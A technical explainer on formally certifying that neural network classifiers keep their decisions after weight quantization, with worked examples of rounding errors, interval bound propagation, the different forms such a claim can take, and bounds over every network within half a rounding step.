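# Certifying that a neural network survives weight quantization, with interval and other sound bounds

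## What rounding the weights does and what a proof about it involves

Quantization means storing the numbers inside a neural network in fewer bits than the network used during training. This makes the network smaller and takes fewer resources to run, but it changes nearly every weight slightly. The network usually behaves much as it did before. A certificate is a proof that a stated behaviour, such as giving the same answer to every input near a given one, still holds after quantization. Work on these certificates combines rounding schemes from model compression with methods from neural network verification for computing ranges guaranteed to contain a network's outputs.

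Almost everyone who deploys large networks accepts the rounding because it saves memory. A language model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, according to *OneComp* (Ichikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software package for compressing models. This reduction can let the model fit on one accelerator chip instead of several.

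### Weights, activations and scores

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. They depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed. The nonlinear function in most verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

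A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive.

### Rounding to a grid

Uniform quantization replaces a real number w with a point on an evenly spaced grid. The scale s is the distance between neighbouring points, in other words the rounding step. The zero point z is the integer that stands for the real number zero, and the bit width b limits the grid to 2^b points. The rule is

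q = clamp(round(w / s) + z, L, U),  ŵ = s · (q − z)

where L and U are the smallest and largest integers available, and clamp replaces anything below L with L and anything above U with U. On an unsigned grid L is 0 and U is 2^b − 1; on a signed one they are −2^(b−1) and 2^(b−1) − 1. The device stores q and computes with ŵ. A whole-number zero point guarantees that zero itself has no rounding error, which matters, as Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, point out, because ReLU and the padding of images produce exact zeros all the time. For weights, which tend to spread evenly around zero, engineers usually set z = 0.

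Quantization moves an unclipped weight by at most half a step, whatever the weight's value. Rounding w / s to the nearest integer changes it by at most 1/2. Without clipping, ŵ = s · round(w / s), so multiplying by s gives |ŵ − w| ≤ s/2.

The half-step bound can fail when a weight is clipped. With a step of s = 0.25 and a signed 3-bit grid with z = 0, the integers run from −4 to 3, so the largest representable value is 0.75. A weight of 1.1 is clipped to 0.75, an error of 0.35, which is nearly three times the half step of 0.125. A weight of 2.1 is also clipped to 0.75, with an error of 1.35. The error of a clipped weight is its distance from the end of the grid, so no bound in terms of s alone can hold for all weights. With 4 bits and the same step, the grid runs from −2 to 1.75, and the half-step bound holds again for 1.1 and for any weight smaller in magnitude.

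One way to rule out clipping is to choose the scale from the largest weight: s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1) on a symmetric grid. If the largest weight is 1.1, the step is about 0.157 at 4 bits and 0.0087 at 8. However, a single large weight increases the step for every weight that shares its scale. Nagel and colleagues describe the choice of scale as a trade-off between clipping error and rounding error. Current practice for language models eases this trade-off by giving each small group of weights, commonly 128, its own scale, so a proof has to use a different half step for each group.

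The half-step bound also assumes that each weight is simply rounded to the nearest grid point, but popular methods do more than this. GPTQ, a standard algorithm for language models, rounds a weight matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error so far. It is designed to preserve the layer's output on sample data. Ichikawa and colleagues explain that this is a different goal from keeping each weight close to its original value. A weight can therefore end up more than half a step from where it started. For a proof about such a network, one can still measure how far each weight moved by comparing the original and quantized weights.

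### What gets rounded, and when

Weight-only quantization stores the weights in few bits and keeps the activations in a higher-precision format. Full quantization rounds both, and the network then usually runs in integer arithmetic. A proof can treat each weight's rounding error as a known number, because the weights are rounded once, before any input arrives. By contrast, the activations are rounded at every layer for every input, and their errors depend on that input. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives a toy network with one hidden layer whose largest output error over a small input region is 0.044 when only the weights are quantized and 0.067 when the activations are quantized too.

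Quantization can be applied after training or simulated during it. Post-training quantization rounds a finished network, using at most a small set of sample inputs to tune the scales. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. Rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent would have no useful gradient. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, is to round on the forward pass and ignore the rounding on the backward pass. Quantization-aware training often gives better accuracy at very low bit widths, but it needs the training pipeline and far more computation. The question of whether a network survives quantization comes up most directly with post-training quantization, because the weights change after the network has been tested or even verified.

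### An example that fails after rounding

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is enough to show the trouble:

h1 = ReLU(0.6 x1 − 0.4 x2)

h2 = ReLU(−0.3 x1 + 0.9 x2)

margin = 1.1 h1 − 0.7 h2

The last line computes the margin, which is one class score minus another. This subtraction is a weighted sum, so it can be folded into the final layer without changing the result. Each coordinate of the input (1.0, 0.5) may vary by up to 0.1, so x1 lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6]. The claim is that the margin stays positive over this whole box.

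The original network's margin is positive throughout the box. The sums inside both ReLUs stay positive there, so the ReLUs change nothing and the margin simplifies to 0.87 x1 − 1.07 x2. Its minimum is 0.141, at (0.9, 0.6), where x1 is smallest and x2 is largest.

Rounding the weights with a step of 0.25, while leaving the activations alone, changes the six weights to 0.5, −0.5, −0.25, 1, 1 and −0.75. None moves by more than 0.1. At (0.9, 0.6) the hidden neurons are now 0.15 and 0.375, and the margin is 0.15 − 0.281 = −0.131, so the property that held before rounding now fails. A test at the centre of the box would have missed this, because the quantized margin there is 0.0625, which is still positive. The quantized network decides wrongly in about a quarter of the box, towards low x1 and high x2.

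It would be natural to conclude that the step was too coarse. The same network with other steps shows that matters are less orderly:

| Rounding step | Weights into h1 | Weights into h2 | Output weights | Lowest margin in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6, −0.4 | −0.3, 0.9 | 1.1, −0.7 | 0.141 |
| 0.125 | 0.625, −0.375 | −0.25, 0.875 | 1.125, −0.75 | 0.155 |
| 0.25 | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.25, 1 | 1, −0.75 | −0.131 |
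| 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 1 | 1, −0.5 | 0.075 |

The claim holds at the finest step, fails at 0.25 and holds again at 0.5. At 0.25 all six rounding errors lower the margin, while at 0.5 two of the larger ones raise it. The direction each weight moves matters as much as the distance, and it depends on where the weight lies between two grid points.

### The same failure in a trained network

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) was the first paper to show that robustness to small input changes need not carry over from a real-valued network to its quantized version, or from one bit width to another. In its constructed example, the grids represent the weights exactly, so the effect comes entirely from rounding activations. One output is 3/8 with three fractional bits, 1/4 with two and 1/2 with one. If the decision threshold lies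 between 1/4 and 3/8, the format with two fractional bits gives a different answer from both the finer and the coarser one.

They then measured how often this happens. They trained a classifier for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. After training, they fully quantized it at 6 to 10 bits. For each of 300 test images, they checked whether changing each pixel by at most one grey level, or two for the last 100 images, could produce a wrong answer. They checked the original network with Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks over the real numbers. For the quantized versions, they wrote the integer arithmetic bit by bit as a logical formula and gave it to an SMT solver, which decides whether any assignment of values satisfies the formula. All the runs finished for 244 images.

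| Bits | Robust before and after | Robust before, attackable after | Attackable before, robust after | Attackable before and after | Accuracy after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 73.4% |
| 7 | 84.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 91.8% |
| 8 | 88.5% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 8.2% | 92.2% |
| 9 | 91.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.2% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.2% | 95.5% |

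Most of the 25.0% is probably ordinary loss of accuracy, which any test set would have revealed. Accuracy fell from 94.7% in the original network to 73.4% at 6 bits, and the figures make most sense if an image that the quantized network gets wrong without any perturbation counts as attackable. The 10-bit effect is smaller but more informative, because accuracy on these images was slightly higher than the original's. Even so, one of the 244 images went from proved robust to attackable, and another went the other way. Giacobbe and colleagues also found images that were robust at 7 bits but attackable at 9 and 10, the same kind of irregularity as in the six-weight example. The experiment shows that a proof about the original network does not automatically hold for the quantized one. It is weaker evidence of how often the proof fails to transfer when a network quantizes well, and it covers only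 one small classifier.

In another experiment from the same work, a network predicted students' mathematics scores, and the solver computed a bound on how far its predictions could differ for two students who were identical except for gender. As the number of bits fell from 10 to 6, this bound grew from 15 points to 22. The average test error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points, with no trend that would have revealed the increase in the bound.

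Newer measurements on larger models show a similar pattern, though without proofs. *Recti-Q* (2026) examines vision models with weights rounded to 4 bits after training. The quantization looked successful on the standard test sets, but some models lost noticeably more accuracy on data of a different kind. In one of the worst cases, DeiT-s, a small vision transformer, lost 4.02 percentage points on sketches.

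### Sound and complete

A verifier takes a network and a claim about it and returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if it never returns true for a false claim. Only a sound verifier can certify a claim; an unsound one is just another test.

Completeness has two definitions in the literature. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns true for every true claim. They note that, by this definition, a program that only searches for adversarial inputs and answers "true" when it finds none is complete, though not sound. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, require a complete procedure to always finish with either a proof or a counterexample. The rest of this report uses this stronger definition.

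A method that is both sound and complete is ideal, but it takes so much computation that most of the other methods in this field were developed as alternatives. The general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take very long in the worst case. In the digit experiment, the median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost 9 hours at 10. For a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, verification was feasible at 6 bits but exceeded the 16-hour limit on every image from 7 bits upwards. Faster exact methods have appeared since, but Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, still describe them as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

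Faster methods that give up soundness can miss real vulnerabilities. Giacobbe and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack on the same quantized networks, and at 7 bits it missed about a tenth of the images that the solver had shown to be vulnerable.

Soundness also depends on the model of computation a proof assumes. A proof about exact real numbers can fail on a machine that rounds every intermediate result. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) calls the assumption of full-precision arithmetic unrealistic for real computers.

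### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest sound method gives up completeness and keeps a lower and an upper bound for every quantity. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, sets out the rules. If x lies in [l, u] and y in [l′, u′], then

x + y lies in [l + l′, u + u′]

x · y lies between the smallest and the largest of l·l′, l·u′, u·l′ and u·u′

ReLU(x) lies in [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]

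The product rule needs all four combinations of endpoints because multiplying by a negative factor swaps the ends. For example, [−1, 1] times [−3, −2] is [−3, 3]. When one factor is a fixed weight, it is enough to multiply both ends by the weight and swap them if it is negative. The general rule is needed when the weight is known only to lie in a range. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends gives the output interval.

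Each rule is easy to prove sound. For the sum, if l ≤ x and l′ ≤ y, then l + l′ ≤ x + y, and the same argument holds for the upper ends. A chain of sound steps is also sound, so applying the rules layer by layer, a procedure called interval bound propagation, gives a range that contains every possible output.

In the original example network, the sum inside h1 lies in [0.54, 0.66] + [−0.24, −0.16] = [0.30, 0.50], and the sum inside h2 lies in [−0.33, −0.27] + [0.36, 0.54] = [0.03, 0.27]. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The margin then lies in [0.33, 0.55] + [−0.189, −0.021] = [0.141, 0.529]. Its lower end is positive, which proves the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs it covers.

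For the version with step 0.25, the same calculation gives [−0.131, 0.256]. The point (0.9, 0.6) is a counterexample, so the property fails for this version. With only the negative lower end, the result would be "unknown", because the true range may be narrower than the computed one.

Computed ranges can be too wide when one quantity appears more than once in a calculation, which is called the dependency problem. For x in [0, 1], x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] because the bounds don't record that both ranges describe the same x. The computed range is exact if the function is continuous and every variable occurs at most once. This is a theorem of Moore from 1966, which *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) restates.

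In a neural network every input feeds many neurons, so the condition almost never holds. Intervals were still exact in the example because h1 and h2 reach their worst cases at the same input. Raising x1 raises h1 and lowers h2, and both changes raise the margin. If the last weight is changed from −0.7 to +0.7, the output equals 0.45 x1 + 0.19 x2. Its true range is then [0.481, 0.609], but intervals give [0.351, 0.739], which is about three times as wide. The extra width can make a proof fail. Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give the example of a small network that outputs a steering angle, which must not exceed 20. Plain intervals bound the angle by [0, 22], which is too loose to prove the limit, but bounds that keep track of the inputs in symbolic form are tight enough to verify it.

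Another remedy is to use zonotopes, which represent each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. If x is 0.5 + 0.5ε, then −x is −0.5 − 0.5ε, and their sum is exactly zero because both contain the same ε. This requires storing more than two numbers per neuron, and a ReLU whose input may have either sign must still be approximated.

Quantization makes the dependency problem worse for bounds on the difference between the outputs of the original and quantized networks. The two networks receive the same input and have nearly the same weights, so most of their variation is shared. Bounding each network separately and then subtracting the ranges ignores this shared variation, and Zhang and colleagues found the resulting error bounds much looser than those from an analysis that follows the difference layer by layer.

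## Stating the claim to be proved

"The network survives quantization" can mean any of four claims, and proving one often doesn't prove the others. Let f be the original network, f_q the quantized one, and f(x)_k the score that f gives to class k on input x. Let W be the original network's weights, and f(x; V) the scores from the same architecture with weights V.

### Four claims

The weight-box claim concerns a single input x with correct class c. Every network whose weights lie within a distance r of the original's has to decide correctly there:

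for all V with |V_i − W_i| ≤ r for every i, and all j ≠ c: f(x; V)_c > f(x; V)_j

Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, frame this as finding the lowest margin that any weights in the box can produce and certifying the input if that margin is positive. They had in mind both attackers who alter a few stored weights to force an error and the non-adversarial changes made by quantization.

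An error bound compares the two networks over a set of inputs X and limits how far any score can move:

for all x in X and all classes k: |f_q(x)_k − f(x)_k| < e

Class agreement ignores the size of the scores and asks only for the same choice, where argmax means the class with the highest score:

for all x in X: argmax f_q(x) = argmax f(x)

In the literature on comparing networks, ε-equivalence means an error bound and Top-1 equivalence means class agreement. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends ε-equivalence for regression, where the output is a number, and Top-1 equivalence for classification. *CEG4N* (2022) applies Top-1 equivalence to a network and its quantized version.

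The last claim leaves the original out altogether:

for all x in X: f_q(x) has property P

For robustness, X is the set of inputs within a small distance of a given image, and P is "class c has the highest score".

### Which claims imply which

| Proved | Also needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-box claim at x with radius r | Quantization moves no weight by more than r and leaves activations alone | Both networks choose the correct class at x |
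| Error bound e on X | The original's margin is at least 2e on X | Class agreement on X |
| Class agreement on X | The original chooses class c throughout X | The quantized network chooses c throughout X |
| The quantized network chooses c throughout X | The original does too | Class agreement on X |

These implications fail without the middle column, and most of their converses fail too. The six-weight network from the previous section shows that the weight-box claim is stronger than necessary for certifying one quantized network. Quantized with a step of 0.5, the network decides correctly at the input (0.9, 0.6). The corresponding weight box has radius r = 0.25, half the step. It also contains the network quantized with a step of 0.25, whose weights each moved by at most 0.1, and that network decides wrongly at the same input. The weight-box claim is therefore false for r = 0.25, even if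 the network to be deployed is the one with step 0.5, which decides correctly.

Class agreement doesn't bound the error, because doubling every score leaves the chosen class unchanged. It also means that the quantized network repeats the original's mistakes. A property can hold for the quantized network even when it fails for the original, as with the few digit images that became robust only after rounding. If the property concerns a value instead of a class, an error bound can transfer it from the original to the quantized network. For example, if the original's steering angle never exceeds 20 − e and quantization changes the angle by at most e, the quantized network's angle never exceeds 20.

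Worst-case difficulty gives no reason to prefer class agreement or error bounds, because finding a violation of either between two ReLU networks is NP-complete. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved this for class agreement in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, and earlier work had shown it for error bounds.

### From an error bound to the same class

Suppose every class score moves by less than e, and the original's margin for class c at x is at least 2e. Then the quantized network also chooses c. In the worst case the score of c falls and the score of some rival j rises, each by less than e, so

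f_q(x)_c − f_q(x)_j > (f(x)_c − e) − (f(x)_j + e) = f(x)_c − f(x)_j − 2e ≥ 0

This holds for every j ≠ c, so c still has the highest score. If scores can change by as much as e, the margin must exceed 2e to rule out a tie.

The factor of two is necessary when we know only e. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a margin of 0.2, and lowering the first and raising the second by 0.11 turns them into 0.49 and 0.51. A margin below 2e doesn't imply a flip, however, because the scores may move together. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses the same condition with class probabilities instead of scores, where it is also sufficient but not necessary.

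Bounding the margin directly avoids the factor of two. In the six-weight network, the output is already a margin. Rounding the weights with a step of 0.125 changes it by less than 0.02 anywhere in the input box. This is below the original network's minimum margin of 0.141, so the decision does not change. A step of 0.25 lowers the margin by between 0.236 and 0.309, and the decision flips wherever the original margin was smaller than the drop.

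Bounding only the predicted class's score does not prove that quantization preserves the decision. Suppose the original network gives the predicted class a score of 1.0 and the other class 0.5, while the quantized network gives them 1.0 and 1.2. The first score is unchanged, but the quantized network predicts the other class. This can happen however large the original margin is, because the bound does not limit the other class's score.

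Zhang and colleagues define their error bound over all outputs, but for classification tasks they restrict it to the score of the class that the original network predicts. Teuber and colleagues found that the code of NeuroDiff, an earlier tool for comparing two networks, also checks only one output, usually the predicted one. Either result is correct for that score, but proving class agreement would also require a bound on the score of every rival class.

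### Which inputs the claim covers

The smallest choice for X is a list of test points. Anyone can then check an error bound or class agreement by running both networks on each point and comparing the outputs, without a bounding method. The weight-box claim needs a proof even at one point, because the box contains infinitely many networks. None of these claims covers inputs outside the list. Weng and colleagues argue that sensitivity at the training points is still informative about new data from the same distribution, but that argument is statistical and not part of the certificate.

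Most proofs use a region around each test point. For a digit image with 784 pixels, letting each pixel change by at most one grey level gives up to 3^784 images, roughly 10^374, which is too many to run. The region is still tiny. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel puts the image outside it, because pixels at the edges of the strokes change by far more than a few grey levels. The region can also be centred on an input that isn't a test point. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) bounds the change in scores around the input that a person would reach by following advice on how to obtain a different decision, such as a loan approval.

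A claim about the whole input domain covers every possible input, and it can be realistic for a controller with only a few inputs. The aircraft collision avoidance networks that verification researchers often use as a benchmark have only five. For images, the domain is almost all noise that no camera will produce, and the proof has to cover that too.

Another option is to let some inputs fail. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) require the outputs to stay within a tolerance on at least a share γ of the input region. They point out that a strict claim does not distinguish a compressed network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs from one that deviates on 10%. They measure the share by volume, but the inputs that occur in use may be concentrated in the part that fails, and an attacker would look for that part.

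### Agreement where the original is confident

The original and quantized networks almost never assign the same class to every input in a large region. The original network's margin is zero on the boundary between two classes, so almost any change to the weights will change the predicted class of some nearby inputs. A better algorithm can't fix this, so the claim itself has to change.

Teuber and colleagues require agreement only where the original is confident. They measure confidence with softmax, which turns scores z into probabilities: softmax(z)_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). For a threshold δ between one half and one, the claim is

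for all x in X: if softmax(f(x))_i ≥ δ for some class i, then argmax f_q(x) = i

This claim was written for pruned networks, which have had neurons removed to save computation, but it makes as much sense for quantized ones. The idea of leaving out inputs on which the network is unconfident comes from *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), which applied it to robustness over the whole input domain for networks with two to five outputs.

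High confidence forces a large margin. If softmax(z)_i ≥ δ, multiplying out gives (1 − δ) exp(z_i) ≥ δ Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j). Each term of the sum is positive, so the inequality also holds with any single rival j in place of the sum, and taking logarithms gives

z_i − z_j ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

At δ = 0.9 the margin is at least 2.20, and at 0.99 at least 4.60. By the 2e argument, the two networks agree on every input where the original's confidence is at least 0.9 if no score moves by more than 1.09. An error bound e over a region also proves agreement wherever in that region the original's confidence is at least 1 / (1 + exp(−2e)), which is about 0.73 for e = 0.5. One error bound therefore gives a usable statement about decisions even over a large region, where proving agreement on every input would be hopeless.

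With more than two classes, the margin condition also admits some inputs with confidence below δ. For ten classes and δ = 0.9, an input with confidence 0.5 can satisfy it. A proof based on the condition is still sound, but a verifier may report a counterexample at an input that the claim does not cover.

Teuber and colleagues tested this on small networks that sort particle jets from the Large Hadron Collider into five classes. They pruned the networks, trained them a little further, and posed 1,600 queries with different thresholds and with input boxes of up to three standard deviations of the data in each direction. Their tool found counterexamples for 1,427 queries and proved 77. For one network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, proving agreement at confidence 0.9 took five minutes. They left out quantized networks because, they say, no current equivalence tool, including their own,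 has a principled argument that its floating-point calculations are sound.

The claim also doesn't require the original network's confident predictions to be correct, so a quantized network can satisfy it by repeating a confident mistake. If the original's confidence never reaches the threshold in X, the claim is vacuously true. Where the original's confidence is below the threshold, the quantized network may output any class, with any confidence, without violating the claim.

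### How the claims differ from test accuracy

Accuracy is the share of labelled test points that a network classifies correctly. If a quantized network agrees with the original on every test point, the two have equal accuracy. They can also have equal accuracy while disagreeing on some points, if quantization corrects as many errors as it introduces.

Quantization can change many of a network's answers while barely changing its accuracy. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 7,854 images. One common 8-bit conversion lowered its accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. It corrected 102 errors, introduced 114, and moved about a hundred other images from one wrong class to another, so 4.07% of all decisions changed. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, compared a 27-billion-weight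 language model, built to choose among fixed options, with its 4-bit version. The net change was six questions out of 31,275, yet 436 answers got worse. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that, across many language models, almost every quantization scheme changed a significant share of the answers, while accuracy mostly stayed within 1%.

Each changed decision is a counterexample to class agreement. Most changes occur at small margins, where the 2e argument allows them. For a small vision transformer, Rane found that 84% of the flips from one conversion were among the 10% of images with the smallest margins. When a conversion badly damaged accuracy, confident decisions flipped too, so the scores must have moved enough to overcome even large margins.

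Certificates can give a lower bound on test accuracy. If the weight-box claim holds at 80 of 100 test points, every weight-only quantization within the box classifies at least those 80 correctly. Test accuracy does not guarantee a correct answer on any other input, even a slightly altered copy of a test image.

### What a claim has to name

Two certificates for "the 8-bit version" of the same network can concern different networks, different inputs and different promises. A claim that someone else can check names five things:

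- The input set, including whether it contains real numbers or only the values that the device accepts. Zhang and colleagues let inputs range over integers and rescale each one for the original network, while Debbas and colleagues start from a box of real inputs.
- The property, with its constants, and whether it limits every score or only one.
- The quantization format: bit widths, scales, zero points, and the rules for clipping and rounding. The name of a conversion recipe is not enough. Rane ran the same 8-bit recipe on ResNet-50 twice, with different samples of 256 images to set the scales, and the two results disagreed on 3.44% of inputs.
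- What the format rounds. Weights, biases, inputs and activations may each have their own format, and some layers may have none. Blagojevich and Sunderland, for instance, kept several parts of their 4-bit models at 16 bits.
- The arithmetic assumed, whether exact real numbers, integers, or floating point in a particular order of operations. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted a server with identical settings and the same 4-bit weights, 20 of 2,400 decisions changed for one model and 22 for another.

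A complete claim for the six-weight network is that the margin is positive for all real x1 in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6] when each original weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.125 without clipping, inputs and activations are not rounded, and all arithmetic is exact.

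## Bounding all networks within half a rounding step

A proof of the weight-box claim covers every network whose weights each lie within a distance d of the original's. If d is half a rounding step, the box includes the network that round-to-nearest produces, as long as no weight lies beyond the end of the grid. The proof therefore doesn't require knowing the quantized weights. However, the box also contains networks that no rounding would produce, and the proof has to hold for the worst of them.

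### Intervals for weights and activations together

Ordinary interval bound propagation multiplies an activation interval by a fixed weight. Here the weight is an interval too. After a ReLU, activations are never negative, so the product of a weight in [w_l, w_u] and an activation in [a_l, a_u] is smallest when the weight is smallest. Its lower end is w_l · a_l if w_l is positive and w_l · a_u if w_l is negative. The upper end follows in the same way from w_u. A neuron's sum, before its own ReLU, therefore lies between

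lower = b_l + Σ_i min(w_l,i · a_l,i, w_l,i · a_u,i)

upper = b_u + Σ_i max(w_u,i · a_l,i, w_u,i · a_u,i)

where b_l and b_u are the ends of the bias interval. If the inputs to the network can be negative, the first layer needs the general product rule with all four combinations of endpoints.

The same calculation has a midpoint-radius form, which writes each interval as a centre plus or minus a radius. Let a weight be w ± d and an activation a ± ρ. Any actual pair of values is (w + δ)(a + α) = wa + wα + δa + δα, with |δ| ≤ d and |α| ≤ ρ. The neuron's sum then has the centre Σ w_i a_i + b and the radius

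Σ |w_i| ρ_i + d Σ |a_i| + d Σ ρ_i

plus the radius of the bias, if the bias is also uncertain. The term with |w_i| ρ_i carries over the uncertainty from earlier layers, d Σ |a_i| is what this layer's own weights add, and d Σ ρ_i comes from the two acting together.

The midpoint-radius form is convenient for analysis and takes only a few ordinary matrix products to compute, but it can give wider bounds than the endpoint form. If a weight and an activation both lie in [0, 2], their product lies in [0, 4], but the midpoint-radius form gives 1 ± 3, which is [−2, 4]. The lower bound is too low because the deviations from the midpoints, δ and α, are both negative when the weight and activation are at their minimums. Their product δα is therefore positive and raises the result, but the radius formula subtracts it.

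Both forms can also cover rounded activations. Widening each activation interval by half an activation step at each end, before passing it on, accounts for the rounding, again assuming no clipping.

### The six-weight network with every weight uncertain

At the input (1, 0.5), the original six-weight network has h1 = 0.4, h2 = 0.15 and a margin of 0.335. If each weight may move by d, each of the two hidden sums can shift by d · (1 + 0.5) = 1.5d. The margin is lowest when h1 is as small as possible, h2 is as large as possible, and both output weights move in the harmful direction:

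(1.1 − d)(0.4 − 1.5d) − (0.7 + d)(0.15 + 1.5d) = 0.335 − 3.25d

The squared terms cancel. The lowest margin reaches zero at d = 0.103, so at this input the network tolerates rounding to nearest with any step up to 0.206.

If the input also varies, with x1 in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6], the bound becomes 0.141 − 3.27d. The worst input is (0.9, 0.6), as it was for the original network, and the limit on d drops to 0.043.

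| Step | d | Lowest margin in the weight box, at (1, 0.5) | Lowest margin in the weight box, over the input region | Lowest margin of the network that rounding produces, over the input region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.071 | −0.268 | −0.131 |
| 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.132 | −0.063 | 0.155 |
| 0.0625 | 0.03125 | 0.233 | 0.039 | 0.212 |

The method can fail to certify a safe network, as the row for step 0.125 shows. The rounded network is safe over the whole input region, and its lowest margin is even higher than the original's 0.141, but the box proof fails. Tighter bounds would not help, because −0.063 is the exact minimum over the box. A network in the box, with each of its six weights shifted by 0.0625 in the direction that lowers the margin, gives the wrong output at (0.9, 0.6). A box proof over the region requires halving the step again.

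The half-step is also a pessimistic choice of d when the rounded weights are available. With a step of 0.25, the half-step is 0.125, but no weight moves by more than 0.1. Setting d = 0.1 gives a lowest margin of 0.010 at (1, 0.5), which proves that this network decides correctly there, while d = 0.125 gives −0.071, which does not prove it. The midpoint-radius form gives 0.335 − 3.25d − 3d², which is −0.020 at d = 0.1, so it cannot prove this result even with the smaller d.

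### Growth with width and depth

These proofs get harder for larger networks because the radius grows with both the number of inputs per layer and the number of layers. In a layer with 100 inputs, all exactly 1, and a half-step of 0.0039 (the 8-bit value for weights between −1 and 1), each neuron's sum has a radius of 100 × 0.0039 = 0.39. Doubling the number of inputs would double that radius. If each neuron in the next layer also has 100 weights, with an average absolute value of 0.1, the incoming radius is multiplied by Σ |w_i| + 100d = 10.39. ReLU then removes at most half of any interval whose centre is positive, so for such neurons the radius grows by a factor of at least five with every layer. The activations usually grow much less, because positive and negative contributions offset each other.

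Part of this width comes from networks that are actually in the box, including one in which all 100 rounding errors push a neuron in the same direction. In practice, rounding errors rarely all push the same way. If they are independent and uniformly distributed between −d and d, their sum has a standard deviation of d√(n/3) for n inputs of 1. Here that is about 0.023, 17 times smaller than the worst case.

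The rest of the width is an artefact of the dependency problem, which appears once a network has two or more hidden layers. Neurons in the second hidden layer all depend on the same neurons in the first, but interval arithmetic treats each one as if it could reach its worst case independently. A tighter bounding method can reduce this extra width, but not the gap between the worst network in the box and a typical rounded one.

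### Linear bounds in the weights of one layer

Weng and colleagues address the dependency problem for the case where only one layer's weights change. The input is a fixed image, so every value computed before that layer is known. They bound each class score above and below by linear functions of the unknown weights. The calculation for a trial value of d is as follows.

1. Run the original network up to the perturbed layer. Let a_i be the activations that enter it.
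2. Each neuron in the perturbed layer has a sum within d Σ |a_i| of its original value.
3. Where a sum keeps the same sign throughout its interval [l, u], ReLU is exactly linear. Otherwise enclose ReLU(y) between two parallel lines, u/(u − l) · y from below and u/(u − l) · (y − l) from above.
4. Work backwards from a neuron in the next layer, replacing each ReLU with the lower or the upper line according to the sign of its coefficient. This gives that neuron's interval, which step 3 needs for its ReLU. Repeat up to the class scores.

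The result is a linear function of the perturbed weights. If c_r is the coefficient with which neuron r of the perturbed layer enters the lower bound on a score, then changing the weight from input i to neuron r by d costs at most d · |c_r| · |a_i|. Adding up these costs gives the minimum over the whole box in closed form:

lowest score = value at the original weights − d · (Σ_r |c_r|) · (Σ_i |a_i|)

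The coefficients allow a weight's effects on a score through different paths to cancel, which intervals do not. Weng and colleagues certify an image if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other score. Directly bounding the difference between the correct class's score and each other score would be tighter for perturbations in the earlier layers, because both scores depend on those layers' weights.

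As d grows, the lower bounds fall and the upper bounds rise, so bisection finds the largest d that the method can certify. For the joint bound on the six-weight network, a search between 0 and 0.25 would try 0.125 (fails), 0.0625 (passes), 0.09375 (passes) and 0.109375 (fails), converging to 0.103.

When two layers change at once, the output contains products of unknown weights and is no longer linear in them. Weng and colleagues then use the closed form only to bound the activations entering the later layer, and continue from there with intervals in midpoint-radius form. If every layer changes, as in ordinary quantization, the method uses intervals from the second layer onwards and loses most of the benefit of the linear bounds. In the lower bound for this case, the paper prints a plus sign before the last term, evidently a misprint for a minus, since a weight of 1 ± 0.1 times an activation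 of exactly 1 would otherwise have a lower bound of 1.1.

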